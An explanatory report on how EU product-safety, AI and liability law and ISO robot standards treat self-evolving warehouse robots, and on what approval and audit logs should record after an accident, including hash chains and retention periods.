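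*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the definition of a safety component. A component now counts if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The recitals exclude AI that serves solely for purposes such as convenience, automation or better performance. A route planner may fit both the definition and the exclusion, since its purpose is efficiency but a fault could send the robot into a crowd. This won't matter in many warehouses, because a safety component is classed as high-risk only if the product also needs a third-party assessment, and a robot that relies on conventional safety systems does not need one.

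The Omnibus also moved machinery to a different part of the AI Act, where most of the act's requirements no longer apply to it directly. Instead, the Commission must add corresponding requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation. The European Union set the following dates for high-risk AI and kept the start of the Machinery Regulation unchanged:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The Omnibus is in force |
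| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation applies |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act requirements apply to systems that are high-risk because of their use |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act requirements apply to high-risk AI in products; the new AI requirements for machinery must apply by this date |

Between January 2027 and August 2028, a manufacturer of warehouse robots may have to meet the Machinery Regulation's rules on self-evolving behaviour before it knows the final AI requirements.

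The requirements that the Commission must carry over include human oversight, set out in Article 14 of the AI Act. Providers must design a high-risk system so that people can understand its abilities and limits, recognise their own tendency to rely on it too much, disregard or override its output, and stop it. The oversight measures must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting. Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each decision. A warehouse could plausibly meet such a duty with a trained supervisor who can see what the robots are doing and stop them, even if a program approves the detours. The final wording for machinery could be more specific.

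The AI Act's treatment of planned changes may not carry over to the machinery rules. Under Article 43(4), a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. But if the system continues to learn after the sale, changes do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation at the time of the first assessment. The European Union did not include Article 43 among the provisions it told the Commission to reflect in the machinery rules.

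For machinery, the condition that the manufacturer "did not foresee or plan" the change has a similar effect, though the definition doesn't require the manufacturer to have documented the change. A manufacturer would still be wise to do so, because according to the recitals its risk assessment should cover foreseen software updates and the robot's intended evolution, and a written range of permitted changes is much easier to prove than what the engineers expected.

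The United States has a comparable rule for medical devices, which can include surgical robots. Since December 2022, US law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application. FDA guidance for devices with AI recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, how they will be developed and tested, and how they affect the device's benefits and risks. The FDA reviews the limits on changes beforehand, whereas most manufacturers of warehouse robots in the EU assess their own limits. The EU also treats surgical robots differently from warehouse robots, because medical devices stayed in the part of the AI Act where Articles 14 and 43 apply directly to high-risk systems.

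### Programs and safety settings under ISO 10218

The international standard ISO 10218, revised in 2025, gives more practical guidance for industrial robot arms. Its first part covers the robot, and its second covers the complete application, including the tool, the workpiece and the surrounding equipment. The second part is aimed mainly at the integrator, the company that assembles the installation. Assessing the arm alone is not enough, because an arm that is safe with a soft gripper may be dangerous with a blade.

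Under the standard, the integrator assesses the risks of the application and then verifies that the protective measures work. A new program can fit within that assessment. For example, if an arm stacks boxes in a different order at the same speed and inside the same fence, the protective measures still work. But if the new program makes the arm carry a heavier part, or swing a part through a space where people load the machine, the integrator's assumptions no longer hold and somebody has to reassess the risks.

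Changes to safety settings, such as speed limits and protected zones, need stricter control because protection depends on them. Many robot controllers restrict access to these settings with a password and calculate a checksum, which works like the hash in an authorisation token. An engineer can compare it with the checksum from the last validation to confirm that the settings are the same, but a match doesn't show that they are still right for a new task. After an intended change, the engineer has to test the affected safety functions and record the new checksum.

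ISO 10218 is a standard, not a law. Under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers who follow a harmonised standard can presume they meet the legal requirements it covers, but only after the European Union has published a reference to it in its Official Journal. The warehouse robot's driving falls mainly under a different standard, ISO 3691-4, which covers driverless industrial trucks.

### Three changes to the warehouse robot

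Whether the detour through the loading bay is ordinary operation depends first on the robot's instructions for use, in which the manufacturer has to describe the intended travel and working areas. If these include loading bays with people in them, the manufacturer foresaw such a detour and should have assessed it, so taking the detour does not change the machine.

If the instructions exclude loading bays, a single trip through the bay is a use outside the intended limits, and for a self-evolving robot it may also show that the control system fails to keep it within its movement space. But one trip is hard to call a modification of the robot. The case for a substantial modification becomes stronger if the warehouse company permanently adds the bay to the robot's map. The bay's lorries and dock edge are new hazards. The change appears to meet all the conditions if the company has to install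 a light barrier at the dock and connect it to the robot's safety controls, but it does not if the robot's existing sensors are enough.

Suppose the manufacturer has assessed gripping forces of up to 80 newtons and the robot starts at 50. After dropping two wet crates, it learns to use 65. The manufacturer already had to assess this intended evolution, so no new assessment is necessary. The robot also must not learn a grip so weak that it drops crates, because the regulation requires control systems to prevent a held object from falling.

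If the robot learned by itself to use 100 newtons, and that force could crush somebody's hand, its control system should have blocked the change, so the robot evidently did not meet the safety requirements when it was sold. If a technician instead raises the limit to 100 newtons deliberately, the warehouse company has made a change that the manufacturer did not plan and that increases a risk. If the company must also reinforce the gripper or add a guard connected to the safety controls, it probably legally becomes the manufacturer.

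A downloaded task is the most likely of the three to change the machine. If the manufacturer offers a program for stacking boxes that it assessed before selling the robot, downloading it is a planned change. But if the warehouse company downloads another developer's program that teaches the robot to open boxes with a knife, that would be a substantial modification. The manufacturer didn't plan for a blade, the hazard is new, and the robot will probably need a guard that stops the knife when someone comes near.

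It is less clear who made the change. The developer wrote the program, but the warehouse company chose the robot, attached the knife and started the task. The company seems the more natural answer, particularly if the developer never knew which robot would run the program. If an integrator installed the whole package, it would be the better candidate. The regulation does not specifically address such downloads, so the parties should agree in their contract who will do the assessment, although a contract cannot remove a legal duty.

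### Who may have to pay for an injury

The revised EU Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, applies to products that go on sale or into service after 9 December 2026. Member states have until that date to write it into national law, and older products stay under the 1985 directive. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive explicitly treats software as a product. It covers injuries to workers, but not damage to property used exclusively for professional purposes. A worker with a broken foot could therefore claim under it, but the owner of a crushed pallet of stock could not.

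The manufacturer is the most likely defendant if the robot's planner, checker or guard was defective. A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the product's ability to keep learning after the sale. The directive's recitals add that a manufacturer who designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this causes. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale, but not if the defect comes from software, updates or a substantial modification within its control. The manufacturer would therefore find it hard to win a case about a robot that taught itself a dangerous grip.

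The safety rules also affect what an injured person must prove. If they show that the robot breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of injury they suffered, the court must presume that the robot was defective, although the manufacturer can try to rebut this. If a self-evolving robot leaves its defined movement space and hits somebody, its breach of the requirement to stay inside that space could be the injured person's strongest argument.

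An integrator can be liable as a manufacturer if it builds several machines into one installation and supplies it under its own name. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, also counts as a manufacturer. For machinery, the directive takes the definition of "substantial" from product safety law, so the condition about protective measures applies here too. In the knife example, the developer could also be liable for defective software, as could the robot's manufacturer if it had authorised the download.

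The directive does not make an operator liable merely for using a product. If the shift supervisor released the bay while lorries were moving, the injured worker's claim against the warehouse company would depend on national rules about negligence, employers' duties and accident insurance, which vary between countries. If a defect in the robot also contributed to the injury, the supervisor's mistake would not reduce what the manufacturer owes the worker, but the manufacturer might be able to recover part of the money from the warehouse company.

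A warehouse company that substantially modifies a robot for its own use could be a harder case. The Machinery Regulation gives the company the manufacturer's duties. The liability directive treats it as a manufacturer only if it then supplies the robot or puts it into service, and defines "putting into service" as the first use of a product that has not been on the market before. One could argue equally well that the modified robot is a new product whose first run in the bay is its first use, or that the robot has been in service for years. The courts have not yet decided, because the directive does not yet apply to any product.

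## What record shows who approved a change and why

Suppose the warehouse robot takes the detour, brakes hard for a worker who steps out from behind a parked lorry, and drops its 40 kg crate on her foot. An investigator can use speed and position data to explain how the crate fell, but needs a record of the plan change to explain why the robot was in the bay. The table lists the questions the investigator would ask and the answers for this accident.

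| Question | Field | Entry for the detour |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the plan change? | Trigger | 10:00:33, fallen pallet blocks aisle 4 |
| What changed? | Old and new plan | Old: aisle 4 to packing station. New: scan bay, then (12, 4), (18, 4), (18, 9), (25, 9) at up to 1.2 m/s |
| What did the checker know? | Observed state | Map 212, load 40 kg, scanner working, dock locked, floor dry (reading from 10:00:30) |
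| Which rules and software did it use? | Versions | Limits version 7, checker version 2.1 |
| What did it decide, and why? | Verdict and reasons | Accepted: scan precedes entry, speed and load within limits |
| Who allowed the change, and by what right? | Approver and authority | Admission program, under limits that the site's safety engineer signed on 3 March |
| When? | Times | Approved 10:00:38, started 10:00:40, approval expires 10:02:00 |
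| What did the robot then do? | Outcome | Emergency stop at 10:00:57, stopped after 1.44 m, crate fell |

The investigator can narrow the cause to two possibilities from the record. The robot should have stopped within 0.9 m at the braking rate in its model, so either the model was wrong or the floor was no longer dry when the robot braked, 27 seconds after the floor reading.

A program approved the detour and can't be held accountable for it, so the entry must be traceable to the person who set the program's limits. If the shift supervisor had approved the detour herself, the record would need her role, the rule that lets someone in that role release the bay, and a copy of what was on her screen.

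The executor should save the whole record, except the outcome, before the robot moves, in case an accident cuts the power. It should also save rejected plans. Otherwise a planner could submit 20 similar detours until one passed, and the log would contain only the approval.

### A staged accident with missing data

Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024), in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, tested how well investigators could work from such data. In February 2024, volunteers in Bristol acted out two accidents in a mock warehouse. In the first, a worker wearing a powered exoskeleton on his arms got into a scuffle with a colleague, who fell. In the second, the same worker was lifting boxes alone when one hit him in the face. A data logger saved 12 values a second, including the positions of his elbows, but a fault that day kept it from receiving anything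 from the muscle sensors.

Two investigators who hadn't seen the accidents interviewed the witnesses and then read the log. The log showed no arm movement during the scuffle, which suggested that the worker might not have pushed his colleague, but without the muscle data they couldn't be confident. In the second accident, where the organisers had deliberately disconnected the exoskeleton, every value dropped to zero, and the investigators correctly concluded that it had lost power.

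But a row of zeros could also mean that the logger has failed, as Winfield and colleagues acknowledge. They recommend a "heartbeat", a regular entry confirming that the robot is switched on and working. A log of plan changes needs one too, because an hour without entries might mean either that nothing changed or that changes weren't being recorded. The investigators also said that they should have read the log before the interviews, but warned that a log can be persuasive and still mislead, because it records only part of what happened.

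### Reasons without an approver

In the MAPLE-K loop, the checker's reasons go into a slot that Baxter and colleagues call *verificationInfo*, and the developer decides which variables it holds. The design doesn't require the checker's version, an approver's name or a history of verdicts. Each verdict can overwrite the last unless the developer declares a list that keeps growing.

Kenghagho, Weibel and colleagues (2025) developed RobAuditor for robots that test medical products for sterility. When a person or the robot submits a query about whether an action is feasible or has succeeded, several small programs called verifiers check the evidence. Each returns a yes-or-no decision, a confidence level, an explanation and, if necessary, a recovery plan. RobAuditor merges these results and stores them with the sensor data. It can then produce an audit trail as a PDF for people and as structured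 text for other programs.

In one demonstration, somebody unexpectedly moved a canister and the robot failed to grasp it. RobAuditor reported the failure in the audit trail and generated a recovery plan, which the robot carried out. The four-part result explains why this plan change was needed, but has no field for who approved it.

Kenghagho and colleagues concede that the confidence figures rest on the designers' own judgement. Their method for merging results, as printed, can also record a failure without explaining it. The method multiplies the probabilities that each part of an action succeeded. If four parts each pass with a confidence of 0.8, the product is 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41. This is below 0.5, so the merged decision is "failed", with a confidence of 0.59. The method then collects explanations only from parts whose decision matches the merged one. Since no part failed, the explanation is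 blank. RobAuditor also stores the separate results, so an investigator could work out what had happened, but a supervisor who saw only the merged result could not.

An investigator may also want to know what else the robot could have done. *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (Temel, 2026) describes TRACE, which saves the alternatives to each decision and the conditions under which the robot would have chosen them. In a simulated warehouse, the robot stopped for a worker 1.5 m away, and the record showed that it would have slowed down instead of stopping if she had been at least 2 m away. An engineer can then judge whether 2 m was a sensible threshold.

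Temel reports that 98.1% of 500 simulated decisions could be fully reconstructed, but also that 23 could not, which would make the figure 95.4%. No investigator has yet tried to use these records, and the records don't include an approver's name.

### The ethical black box and IEEE 7001

A buyer who wants a robot with a good log could ask for one that follows a standard. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, describe the draft of a standard on transparency from the engineering association IEEE. For accident investigators it sets five levels, each of which includes the ones before:

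1. The robot records the situation around it.
2. It logs sensor readings, users' commands and motor outputs, with dates and times.
3. The log follows an existing standard and includes high-level decisions.
4. The log includes the reasons for those decisions.
5. The designers supply tools for visualising the log.

IEEE published the final version, IEEE 7001-2021, in March 2022. IEEE lists the standard as active and lists no current projects for its working group (IEEE, 2022).

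Under the draft, a robot complied if it reached level 1 for any one of five groups of people. For users, level 1 requires a manual. A claim that a robot "complies with IEEE 7001" may therefore not cover its log, so the warehouse should ask specifically for level 4 for accident investigators. Even at that level, the log would contain the supervisor's command to approve the detour but might not show whether she had the authority to give it.

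When the draft appeared, robots in general had no logging standard that could satisfy level 3. Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, proposed one for robots that interact with people. They modelled the box on aircraft flight recorders and called it "ethical" because they consider it irresponsible to use such robots without one. Data flows only from the robot to the box, so the box can't affect what the robot does. They published the proposal as draft 0.1 and asked for comments. The paper on the staged accident still cited it as a draft in 2024.

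The draft requires the name and contact details of a person responsible for the robot, which the other designs don't. But that person may not have helped approve a particular plan. The fields for the robot's decisions and the reasons for them are optional. Once the memory is full, new records overwrite the oldest. At one record every two seconds, a memory with room for 10,000 records would lose an approval from the start of a shift after about five and a half hours.

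### Detecting a changed record

The black box draft protects each log record with a checksum meant to catch accidental damage. Someone tempted to edit the log after an accident could alter a record and calculate a new checksum to match.

A digital signature gives stronger protection against tampering. The approver's system signs the record with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check whether the record has changed since. But if the records are only signed separately, someone could delete a whole record without being detected.

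A hash chain links the records so that deletions can be detected too. The toy hash used for the authorisation token can illustrate this if each entry's hash starts from the previous one instead of from zero. The entries below contain a time, a verdict (1 for accepted, 0 for rejected) and the approver's number. Suppose the program rejected a plan at 10:04 because a lorry was about to leave, and somebody later changes the verdict to "accepted" to justify the robot having driven anyway.

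| Original entry | Hash | Entry after the edit | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000, 1, 7 | 3630 | 1000, 1, 7 | 3630 |
| 1004, 0, 7 | 1561 | 1004, 1, 7 | 1592 |
| 1010, 1, 9 | 2921 | 1010, 1, 9 | 8926 |

The last entry is the same in both versions, but its hash has changed, as would every hash after it. The culprit could recalculate them all, so the warehouse has to send the latest hash regularly to somebody outside the company, such as its insurer. If it does so every hour, nobody can secretly rewrite anything older than an hour. Entries made since the last hash was sent can still be rewritten, and these matter most just after an accident, so an emergency stop should also send the latest hash.

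In *Open, Reproducible and Trustworthy Robot-Based Experiments with Virtual Labs*, Alt, Picklum and colleagues (2025) describe a database that stores robots' records under cryptographic hashes, which they say makes any change detectable. A reader can detect a change this way if they know the original hash from another source.

A chain also preserves the order of events when the timestamps are wrong. In the black box draft's example, a "Run" command has the same timestamp as a "Halt" command, although there are seven other records between them. This is probably a copying error, but matching timestamps in a real log could leave an investigator unsure which command came first.

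The recorded state can be false even if the log entry is signed. If the sensor reported a dry floor when the floor was wet, the log will contain a signed entry of "floor dry". An investigator can check that entry only against other evidence, such as the stopping distance of 1.44 m.

A signature also can't show that the approver understood the plan. It proves that somebody used her key, but on a shared computer that might have been someone else. A perfectly protected log of the Waymo agent's "No" about the school bus would have shown what the agent answered, but not whether the agent had misread the picture or hardly looked at it. The time between opening a request and approving it offers a hint. Nobody can assess a route through a busy bay in one second, but a supervisor who took forty seconds may have been on the phone instead of checking the route.

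### What EU law requires

Two EU laws contain logging duties that could apply to the robot.

| Law and scope | What the log must contain | Who must keep it | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation, machines in general | Data on interventions, and versions of safety software uploaded after sale | The manufacturer must build in the log; the text doesn't say who stores it | Five years after the upload |
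| Machinery Regulation, self-evolving machines | Data on safety-related decisions by software that performs a safety function | As above | One year after collection |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Events that help to identify risks and substantial modifications and to monitor the system | The provider and the company using the system, each for logs under its control | At least six months |

National authorities can obtain these logs with a reasoned request. Under the Machinery Regulation, the logs serve "exclusively" to demonstrate that the machine meets the regulation's requirements, so an injured worker has no right under it to see them. The worker would have to rely on other law, such as the new Product Liability Directive, which provides for court orders to disclose evidence.

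Because of the Omnibus, the AI Act's logging rules no longer apply directly to machinery. The Commission will probably carry logging over into the machinery rules, since it belongs to the same group of requirements as human oversight, but the retention period could differ.

The Machinery Regulation clearly covers only one of the fields derived above, software versions, and only for safety software. If the robot's planner keeps learning and its checker performs a safety function, the one-year rule should cover the checker's decisions, and probably the state and reasons behind them, though the regulation doesn't list what the record must contain. The rule probably doesn't apply if the planner is a fixed search algorithm, even when the detour is identical.

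Neither law expressly requires a record of what triggered a change like this one, which plan it replaced, who approved it, or where the approver's authority came from. The Machinery Regulation doesn't define "intervention". A technician who raises the speed limit has probably intervened, but a supervisor who approves a detour may not have. For remote biometric identification, the AI Act does require the log to identify the people who verified the results.

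The required retention periods are short. A worker generally has three years to bring a claim under the Product Liability Directive, and the company may lawfully delete the record of the decision before then. The Machinery Regulation requires machines to collect evidence of interventions in their safety-relevant software, but it doesn't require hash chains or signatures for the logs.

### How much to keep

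Accident investigators want far more recorded than the law requires. *Ethical governance is essential to building trust in robotics* sets out the principle that it should always be possible to find out why a system made a decision. Simple recorders do not make this possible. Event recorders in driverless cars showed what had gone wrong but not why, according to the IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*. A World Economic Forum article (2022) describes an ethical black box that records all the information a robot acts on, which can include voices and images.

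Recordings from a loading bay can contain the voices and images of people at work. EU data protection law allows a company to keep personal data only as long as it needs them for a stated purpose, and "in case of an accident" could justify keeping almost anything. Approval records are also personal data, and a manager could use them to rank supervisors by speed, which would encourage hasty approvals. The log could identify each approver by staff number, with the list of names kept separately and opened only for an investigation.

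Manufacturers have their own reason to limit access, because a list of every alternative a planner considered could help a competitor copy the planner. Hash chains ease the conflict over access somewhat, since the insurer can hold the latest hash without seeing the records.

Storage is a serious objection to recording everything. Temel estimates that a full record of ten decisions a second takes 1.7 to 4.2 GB per robot per day, or more than 30 million GB for 100,000 robots over six months. Approval records are much smaller. If a warehouse makes 100 plan changes a day and each record takes 5 KB, five years of records take about 0.9 GB, less than one robot's full log for a single day. The warehouse can therefore keep every approval for years, and the storage objection applies mainly to images and sensor readings.

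For those, Temel proposes keeping full detail for 24 hours, then keeping it only for decisions the system has flagged and summarising the rest. This would suit the accident with the crate, because an emergency stop is easy to flag. It would work less well if the robot brushed against somebody without detecting the contact and she reported it two days later, because the pictures from the bay would be gone even though the approval was still on file.
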